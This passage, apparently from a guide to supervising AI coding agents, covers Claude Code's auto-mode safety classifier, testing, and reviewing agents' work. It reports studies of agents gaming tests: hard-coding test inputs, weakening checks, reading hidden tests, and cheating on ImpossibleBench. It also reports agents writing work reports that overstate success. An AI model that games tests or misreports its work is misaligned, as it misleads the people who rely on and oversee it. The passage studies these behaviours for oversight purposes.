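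Permission given in conversation has to be specific. "You can force-push" isn't enough to permit a force push, which overwrites a branch's history, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and some blocks can't be lifted by any message.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can still approve the blocked action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. If the classifier doesn't return a verdict, Claude Code generally denies the action.

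In an unattended run there may be nobody to prompt. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that Claude Code would end such a run once it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent carries on. This saves the rest of a night's work, but the agent may finish without an important step. If the classifier had blocked the test of the nightly job, the owner might wake to a finished script that had never been run. She should check the list of blocked actions before trusting the result.

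Sub-agents go through the same checks as the main agent, plus two more. The classifier reviews the brief before a sub-agent starts and reviews the sub-agent's work when it finishes. If the classifier flags the work, the main agent still receives the sub-agent's report, with a warning at the top.

### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) notes that an administrator had to approve its use. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that its classifier might let some risky actions through.

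The Pro plan got it in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In June, customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services became able to opt in (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Auto mode has since become the default for enterprise customers too. In August, Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month, but according to its documentation of 23 September, their sessions still started in manual mode. With version 2.1.283 or later, sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed on 12 November. Administrators can turn auto mode off. Manual mode is still the default for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for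 programs that run Claude Code without an interactive session. In those programs, manual mode blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people don't read permission prompts carefully enough for the prompts to offer much protection. Users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying attention when they have to approve too many actions. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most commands are harmless.

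Many Claude Code users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About half of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic also says that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow things like any Python program, which is nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users who had given up most of manual mode's intended protection is between roughly a quarter and a half.

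Many users who would move to auto mode were not reviewing every command before, which matters when comparing auto mode with manual approval.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

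Just 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers blocked only six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. That seems a small benefit for all the interruptions, at least if people review as casually as these testers did.

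Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more permission prompts, they blocked about 5%. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline may have come from a change in who was counted, because people who approve commands without reading them get through more prompts. Fatigue also can't be the whole problem, since 17% is already very low.

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers usually do. The code wasn't theirs, and they might have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They also didn't know the project, which would make it harder to notice that a command was out of place. But they knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful. Developers working on their own live systems would probably do better than 13.6%, but they seem less likely to get close to 89% after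 a day of prompts.

The 89% figure has problems too. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a dozen, auto mode's result depends on a dozen judgements repeated many times. The commands were also "clearly dangerous" and unrelated to what the agent was doing, which should make them easier to catch than an overeager action that follows from the task.

### What auto mode misses

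An earlier test, which Anthropic reported in March, used 52 real overeager actions collected from its employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees.

Reducing one error rate tends to raise the other. The quick first stage on its own missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage eliminated most of those needless blocks but let more overeager actions through. This seems a reasonable compromise, since people can switch the tool off and many would go back to bypass mode if it needlessly blocked one action in 12.

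In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which the user hadn't mentioned.

Suppose a job sends 1,000 actions to the classifier, and two of them are dangerous. At these error rates, the classifier would block about four of the 998 harmless actions on average. Its chance of catching both dangerous ones is 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, which leaves a 31% chance that at least one gets through. Over ten such jobs, at least one dangerous action would almost certainly get through.

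That calculation assumes the misses are independent. They might not be, because both dangerous actions could come from the same misunderstanding about what the user had agreed to. In the extreme case, the classifier would either catch both or miss both, so the chance that something gets through would fall to 17%, but both actions would get through whenever one did.

The needless blocks do little harm, since the agent can usually try something else. But in this example, the classifier would block about six actions, four of them wrongly. A user who checks the list of blocked actions may start approving them out of habit, which is the problem auto mode was meant to solve.

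A person with the testers' 13.6% success rate would let at least one of the two dangerous actions through 98% of the time, so auto mode still does far better on these figures. It may do worse than someone who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic acknowledges this and advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

The 17% is very uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which would put the 31% in the example between 17% and 51%. The sample also isn't random, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, and misses any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier's first stage and to choose what information the classifier should see, and a system usually does somewhat worse on cases its designers haven't already used.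 On the other hand, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and its current default, the newer Sonnet 5, may be better at this.

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks came from a set Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples. But Apollo designed the attacks to be hard to catch, so neither figure is an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

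### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

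This is the only one of Anthropic's comparisons that counts actual harm, so it would be the most important if the two groups of sessions were alike. They probably weren't, because users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) interviews an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but switches it off and checks each command by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, the manual group will contain more of the dangerous work and more of the serious accidents, even if manual approval is safer for that work.

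The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 20 in each mode contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all 20 harmful ones in each mode, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers that would rule this out, or say how often the grading model agreed with people.

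The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are fairly weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm. They are somewhat better evidence against a large increase in serious harm, which would probably have shown up here.

### Who tested these reviewers

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests of auto mode, including the prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs, and it chose which results to publish. It has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without stopping. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

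OpenAI's evidence for Auto-review has the same limitation. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. These figures are broadly similar to Anthropic's, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

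A more convincing study would randomly assign developers to manual approval or auto mode for several months on their own projects and have an outside group count the harm in every session. It would need to be large because serious accidents are rare.

Even so, the case for automatic review over routine prompts is fairly strong, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for testers' unfamiliarity with the code to explain all of it. The case that automatic review is better than a careful person is much weaker, and neither company claims that it is.

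### Which actions to keep for a person

The customers in Vorwerck's article, whom Anthropic presumably picked because they were satisfied, still keep some decisions for people. The Gusto engineer weighs the time auto mode saves against what it could plausibly get wrong and how catastrophic that would be. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, because he doesn't like Claude communicating with other people on his behalf. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but he checks each of Claude's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before it goes out.

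For the shop, this suggests leaving reading, editing and testing to auto mode and using rules for the few actions that affect customers or the live accounts. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code applies deny rules and explicit ask rules before the classifier evaluates an action, so these rules don't depend on a model's judgement. The owner could forbid any command that connects to the live database and require approval for the tool that sends email.

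She might then see two or three prompts in a whole job, each about something she understands. She would probably pay more attention to these, as people seem to do with plans, but the testers' 17% early in their sessions is a reason not to rely on this too much. If the prompt shows only a long command, she may approve it without realising that it would email every customer.

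## Testing: what a passing test shows

The owner's rules may keep the agent away from the live accounts, but she still doesn't know whether the nightly job works. The usual way to find out is with a test, a short program that sets up a situation, runs part of the software and compares the result with what the test's author expected. A pass shows that the two matched in that one situation. How useful a pass is depends on which situations the author thought of and on what the agent did to get it.

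### The test loop

An agent usually tests its code like this:

1. It looks for existing tests of the code it is changing, and often writes new ones.
2. It runs the tests with a terminal command.
3. It reads the output, which lists the failures and typically gives the expected and actual results.
4. It edits the code or, sometimes, the test.
5. It runs the tests again, and repeats the cycle until they pass or it gives up.

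Either kind of edit in step 4 can turn a failure into a pass. Changing the test is right if the test was wrong, but it can also hide a fault in the code.

If the software has a web interface, the agent can also test it in a browser. It starts the application, clicks and types as a user would, and takes screenshots, which the harness adds to the model's context as images. This can reveal a banner covering the "Buy" button, which a test of the code behind the button would miss. But screenshots don't reveal errors that never appear on the screen. If the agent places an order in a staging copy of the shop, it will see the same confirmation page whether the accounts later hold one entry for that order or two.

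### Existing tests and the agent's own

Tests that existed before the agent started are fairly independent evidence, because nobody wrote them to suit the agent's code. They are good at catching damage to older features, but they may never run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by coding agents. According to a summary in *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents added in Java, but only 27.0% in Python.

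An old test can also keep passing after it has stopped being useful. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which Claude Code, Codex and a third agent repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. One would expect this from the test loop, since a passing test gives the agent no error to react to.

Tests that the agent writes for its own code cover the new feature, but they tend to reflect the agent's misunderstandings. An agent that assumes orders never change probably won't test a changed order.

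Milanese and colleagues conducted the largest study of such tests, comparing 18,375 pull requests involving coding agents with 95,759 apparently written by people alone, all from the same 391 Java projects. Within a project, and allowing for the size of the change, the odds that a pull request changed any tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. Agents added tests more often than people did, but modified and deleted old ones less often. Their new tests were also more likely to check the result.

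The study found no difference in coverage, which is how much of the changed code the tests ran. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less, but this result comes from just 11 projects. The researchers conclude that the link between agents and test quality remains uncertain. The study includes only merged pull requests. Because people had a chance to improve or reject the worst tests before merging, tests from an unsupervised agent may be worse.

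Coverage is a limited measure in any case, because a test can run a line of code without revealing that the line is wrong.

### Three passing tests and a duplicate order

Suppose the nightly job sends the accounting database a $60 entry for order 1041. The database saves the entry, but the network fails before the confirmation reaches the job. After 30 seconds without a confirmation, the job treats the request as failed and sends it again. The accounts now contain two $60 entries for the same order.

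The agent has written three tests, and the job passes all of them:

1. The sample test copies 20 orders and checks for 20 correct entries. The network works throughout, so the job never has to retry.
2. The repeat test runs the job a second time and checks that it adds nothing. It passes because the job keeps a record of the last order number it copied.
3. The timeout test replaces the database with a stand-in that ignores the first request and accepts the second. It checks that there is exactly one entry at the end, and there is, because the first request saved nothing.

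The sample and repeat tests are the ones in the plan that the owner approved. The timeout test sounds like what she needs, and it runs the retry code, so a coverage report wouldn't show a gap there either. The mistake is in the stand-in, which treats a request that gets no reply as one that never arrived. The agent made the same assumption when it wrote the job.

A test can expose the fault only if its stand-in saves the entry and then drops the reply. When the job retries, the test finds two entries for order 1041 and fails.

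One fix is for the job to give each entry an identifier before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry, and for the database to refuse a second entry with the same identifier. The order number alone wouldn't work as the identifier, because a changed order needs a correcting entry under the same number. The database check also protects the accounts in situations nobody tested.

### Code that only passes the tests

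The timeout test failed to catch an honest mistake. A different problem is that the agent keeps editing until the tests pass, and many programs can pass the same tests without solving the user's problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls it "visible-test overfitting" when the code depends on details of the tests, such as their sample inputs. The agent could also weaken a test it can't get to pass, for example by changing the check in the dropped-reply test from "exactly one entry" to "at least one entry". All the tests would then pass, but the job would still duplicate orders.

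*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test results can differ from how well the software works. The study gave agents 30 tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set that tested the same features in combination and added no new requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group some rows, while a withheld test would do both in one query.

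The researchers then calculated each agent's gap, which is its pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the withheld ones. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the model, but Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones. Giving agents more rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" with the test inputs hard-coded into it.

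Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursues the score at the expense of the real goal. The term is probably too strong for many of the failures. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. The agent may just have failed to make the features work together. In either case, an owner who relies on the visible tests gets broken software.

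The gap never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on some tasks over 25,000 lines. Even the smallest task took about 1,500 lines, several times as many as the nightly job.

### Measuring cheating

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating more directly by altering the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. The agents were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. An agent that did so would fail, so any pass meant it had cheated, for example by changing a test or treating the tested case specially.

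GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks taken from SWE-bench when one expected result was wrong, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems altered the same way. When the tests contradicted each other, its rate on the SWE-bench tasks was 54%. These models are now more than a year old, and the tasks offered no honest way to pass, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The experiment is more useful for its comparison of remedies, which used the contradictory tests:

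| Remedy | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench tasks | 55% | 50% |
| A way to report a faulty task and stop | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| A way to report a faulty task and stop | o3, SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |

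The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. They nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but made much less difference on realistic ones. Giving the agent a way to report the problem and stop greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A line like "If a test looks wrong, stop and tell me" is easy to add to a request, but somebody still has to read the agent's message after an unattended run.

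Letting agents see their test failures and try again raised their average success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

Cheating was still a problem in June 2026 and was the main reason METR couldn't get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sometimes the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

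METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Counting it as success makes the estimate more than 20 times as long, so someone who looked only at the passes would have greatly overestimated what the model could do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which means it had flagged every attempt at them. METR says the wording of its prompts and tasks may affect how much a model cheats, so the rate may differ in other tools.

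*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026) leaves solutions or withheld tests where an agent can find them and records whether it opens them. An agent might also cheat in ways the benchmark doesn't detect, so the measured rate of cheating is a minimum.

### Withheld tests and random inputs

Tests that the agent never sees are harder to cheat. In the ImpossibleBench experiment, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks because they had less to work from. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks, though agents could still write code just to pass the tests.

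A sensible compromise for the shop would be to let the agent use its own tests and have a programmer keep a few others outside the sandbox. Leaving those tests unmentioned isn't enough, as GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows. They lose some of their value each time somebody reports a failure to the agent, because it can then write code for that particular case. They also share a basic weakness with all tests, which is that a programmer who doesn't think of a dropped reply won't test for one.

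Randomly generated inputs make testing depend less on what the programmer foresees. The programmer states a rule that should always hold, and a program generates hundreds of situations and checks the rule in each. For the nightly job, the rule might be that after the job has run, the entries for each order add up to its current total. The program would create orders, change some of them, interrupt the network at random moments and run the job.

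This rule covers both faults the job has had so far. If the job records a $60 order twice, its entries add up to $120 instead of $60. If a customer reduces an order from $240 to $190 and the job misses the change, the entries still add up to $240 instead of $190. The owner can also judge the rule without reading any code, so it is better to show her the rule than the tests.

The generator still has to create the conditions that trigger the bug. If it interrupts the network only before the database saves an entry, it will miss the duplicate just as the timeout test did, even after hundreds of tries. If it tries 10,000 orders and drops one reply in 100 after the entry has been saved, it will have about 100 chances to find the duplicate. But a fault that needs a one-in-a-million coincidence would turn up in only about 1% of runs of this size.

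Without a stated rule, testing with random inputs mostly finds crashes. The nightly job doesn't crash when it duplicates an order, so such testing would miss the fault. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes an AI system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Only 8% belonged to the categories that testing with random malformed input is good at finding. The company hasn't named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count.

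### A second model as a check

A verifier agent can look for missing tests and signs of cheating. It is probably most useful if it gets the owner's original request and can run its own tests, because a verifier that only reads the agent's tests may accept the same wrong assumption about timeouts.

When Zhong and colleagues used a second model to detect cheating, it caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks. Newer models may detect more, but their own cheating may also be harder to catch.

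### Mathematical proof

A proof can cover cases that nobody thought to test. Somebody writes a formal description of what the software should do, in a language precise enough for a computer to reason about. A person or a model then constructs a proof that the code meets this description for every possible input, and a small, separate program checks each step. Lean is currently the best-known language for this. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language* quotes Amazon's argument for Lean, which is that "Testing checks the cases you thought of", whereas a proof covers every case.

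AI has made proofs much cheaper. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, while a similar job had taken three specialists five months. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook explains that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can now run its existing proof tools on changes made by agents.

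The formal description is the weak point. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, recommends checking the description's meaning before generating any code or proof, and Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. If the description of the nightly job makes the same faulty assumption as the timeout test's stand-in, that a request without a reply never arrived, the proof may succeed even though the job will still record orders twice.

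A proof may also apply to a simplified model of the software. For Cedar, its language for access permissions, AWS keeps a model in Lean that is about a tenth of the size of the real code. According to the Lean project, AWS proves properties of the model and then uses differential testing, which runs the model and the real code on the same inputs and compares the results. AWS therefore still relies on tests to connect the proof to the program people run.

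According to Inc. Russia, the software-testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the verified code with its own tests. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells testing, but the claim is plausible, since a proof about code doesn't cover hardware failures or user mistakes. The founders of Proofcraft, a verification company, warn that letting AI write the formal descriptions could give developers a false sense of security.

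### Project C2

On 30 November 2026, AWS announced a tool that writes its own formal descriptions. Brooker (2026) presents it in *Project C2* as a way to find rare bugs that the most advanced models miss. It is available as a preview to a limited group of customers, who give it a link to their code and a sentence or two about the kinds of bug they want to find.

Wheatley (2026), in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, and MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026) describe how it works:

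1. An agent reads the code and its documentation to work out what the software is supposed to do.
2. It writes this as a formal description and tries to prove that the code meets it.
3. Where the proof fails, it writes an ordinary test to find out whether the bug is real.
4. It rates how serious the bug is and proposes a fix.

The test in step 3 is valuable because a proof can fail even when the code is correct, for instance if the description is mistaken. Developers can run a test that reproduces the bug and check for themselves.

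AWS tried C2 on 22 widely used open-source databases and storage systems. MarketBeat reports that Brooker, in his keynote, put the total at nearly 800 reproducible bugs, or about 36 per system. This is probably the figure closest to the source, though CNA's *Amazon's AWS unveils new software bugfinder at annual conference* gives "around 800" and CIOL (2026) gives "more than 800". Brooker said some of the bugs could cause data loss or corruption. Wheatley mentions one in a system used for payments that could have charged customers twice, much as the nightly job records an order twice.

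This is promising, especially for timing faults that ordinary tests rarely trigger. But the count comes from the company selling the tool, and neither the keynote reports nor the press coverage gives the number of bugs C2 missed, the number that were serious, or the number another AI tool would have found with the same budget. Databases are also a favourable case, because their documentation usually states what they guarantee.

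The nightly job has only a plan and a couple of hundred lines of code. C2 might well find the duplicate, since the plan rules out repeated orders. But if the plan still lacked a rule for changed orders, an agent reading the code could conclude that the job is meant to copy each order once and ignore later changes, and then prove that it does.

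## Reviewing the finished work

Once the tests pass, the agent submits the nightly job, usually as a pull request, and a reviewer decides whether to merge it. The reviewer probably didn't watch the agent work, so the decision depends on the evidence submitted with the code.

### What the reviewer receives

In Antigravity, the agent writes a walkthrough, which states what it did and how it checked the result. In other tools, its final message or the description on the pull request serves the same purpose. The reviewer can usually look at other evidence too:

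| Evidence | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | The agent writes it | It may be wrong or leave things out |
| Screenshots and recordings | A browser tool captures them, but the agent chooses what to show | They cover only what appears on the screen |
| Diff | Git calculates it | It shows changes to code, not to data |
| Test results | A test program produces them, often from tests the agent wrote | They cover only the situations tested |
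| Command log | The harness records it | It is long and mostly routine |

The walkthrough is entirely the agent's account, while the diff and the log are independent of that account. "All tests pass" in a walkthrough is the agent's claim, but if the project's pipeline reruns the tests and records the result, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on that claim. However, the agent may still have written the tests.

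### Artifacts or logs

Google argues that reviewers should check artifacts instead of logs, and describes screenshots and walkthroughs as "the necessary and sufficient context" for validating an agent's work. The first part of this argument is reasonable, since most people would rather read a short report than a long log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined real coding sessions and found that the median session had 59 actions, while the agent's final report made only four claims.

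It is much harder to believe that artifacts are sufficient. Suppose the agent writes this walkthrough:

> The nightly job copies new orders into the accounts and emails you a summary. I ran it on 20 sample orders, and all 20 entries are correct. Running it a second time added nothing. If the database doesn't reply within 30 seconds, the job sends the entry again. All three tests pass.

Every sentence in the walkthrough is true, but the job still records an order twice when the database's reply gets lost, and the walkthrough presents the code responsible as a feature. A screenshot of the 20 correct entries would make the owner more confident without showing her what happens when a reply is lost.

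The log wouldn't help either, because nothing went wrong while the agent was testing. The best place to find this fault is the diff, where a programmer could read the retry code and ask what happens if the first request did arrive.

### How accurate agents' reports are

Agents' reports often aren't as truthful as that walkthrough. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 162 of the reports (37%), and 100 of those had more than one such claim. "Unsupported" means that the agent claimed more than its records established, so some of these claims may have been true.

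Of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported, 69% overstated the agent's success, and only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Such reports are probably convincing because the agent did take the actions it describes, in this case running the tests and pushing the result.

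Resolving a challenged claim took 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time on average, with a median of 5.6 minutes. These figures don't include the time users spent noticing the problem or thinking about it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports mentioned, on average, about 9% of the agent's actions. Some omission is inevitable, since a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reviewer can't use an incomplete report as a warning sign.

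The most useful result for reviewers is that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log. When agents followed their plans, the reports tended to match the log better. The researchers measured this by reducing each plan, log and report to a sequence of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and then comparing the report with the plan and the log. This is a coarse measure, especially for a report with four claims, and it doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

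This would matter for the nightly job if the agent switched from order numbers to dates partway through. The walkthrough might still describe the job as copying "every order with a higher number", as the approved plan did. An owner who compared the two would find that they agreed.

Both studies use SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, so they aren't independent. About 83% of its sessions come from Claude Code, so the results may not apply equally to other agents.

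*AgentSWE* (2026), a smaller study in which coding agents had to build other agents, suggests which statements to check first. Nine of the agents' final reports contained unsupported claims, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program worked on both development cases, although it had never run that version of the file. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. With so few cases, the true rate of conflict among such reports could still be as high as 13%, but it seems sensible to believe an agent that admits a problem and focus on checking claims of success.

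Studies of pull request descriptions report more favourable results. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a clear mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, another coding agent. Among mismatches classified by hand, the most common type was a description of changes that the agent hadn't made.

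The gap between 1.7% and 37% comes mostly from what the researchers measured. Gong and colleagues calculated a score from three rough signals: whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the change included the kinds of file the description mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. In a check against human judgement, the score caught only 55% of the real mismatches. It also can't test a claim like "this fixes the bug".

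*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) likewise reports that agents' descriptions are about as similar to their code as people's are, or slightly more so. But similarity doesn't establish correctness. The walkthrough above, for example, would closely match the nightly job's code.

### What happened to real pull requests

Another way to judge agents' finished work is to see what projects did with it. The main figures come from two studies that used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests that 489 Python projects had merged or rejected by 20 November 2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents and 4,027 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025, and looks for reverts (commits that undo an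 earlier change) in the 90 days after each merge.

| Author | Merged, raw rate | Merged, adjusted rate | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 76% | 84% | 10.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 90% | 74% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 54% | 64% | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 69% | 60% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 38% | 43% | 14.5% |
| People | About 85% | Not given | 11.5% |

The agents' raw merge rates are calculated from counts that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues published. Their adjusted rates come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between projects, since some merge nearly everything and others are strict. The adjustment puts Claude Code ahead of Codex, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Anyone choosing an agent by its merge rate should check whether that rate is raw or adjusted.

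A merge is also weak evidence that somebody checked the code. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset and 98.2% of those from Codex. Some reviewers presumably read the code and had nothing to add, but others may not have read it.

Only Devin's revert rate was significantly higher than people's, and Codex's was about half of people's. These rates look reassuring, but Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses faults that somebody fixed by rewriting the code without mentioning a revert, and it may count reverts of another person's change to the same file.

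The comparison with people is also uneven because the human and agent pull requests come from partly different projects. The human ones come from 810 projects, which contained 9,750 of the agent pull requests. Codex's revert rate is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them come from projects outside the human sample, where reverts may be less common.

Claude Code's merged work needed fewer follow-up commits per changed line than people's work did, mostly because its pull requests were larger, so the commits were divided by more lines. The median was 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. The median pull request had 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for people.

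Mazloomzadeh and colleagues measured quality differently, by whether a change later turned out to have introduced a bug. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents did about as well or slightly better, though most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

Together, these results suggest that the agent code that projects accepted in 2025 was roughly as good as the human code they accepted. They don't show that the projects could have skipped review. Reviewers rejected 2,135 of the 9,428 agent pull requests (23%), and without review those would have been merged too. Some were probably duplicates or no longer needed, but maintainers' verdicts on benchmark patches suggest that many had real faults.

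Both studies also predate the models released in 2026. Newer agents probably write better code, but people also give them larger jobs, so the revert rate may have risen or fallen.

### Whether review keeps pace

The newer data mostly cover the amount of work and who checks it. The amount matters even if code quality stays the same. If a team merges twice as many changes and the same share needs reverting, it has twice as many to revert, and someone has to notice each fault first.

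GitHub users often merged agents' work unread at first, but they appear to have become more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to close to 14%, about the same as for pull requests by people.

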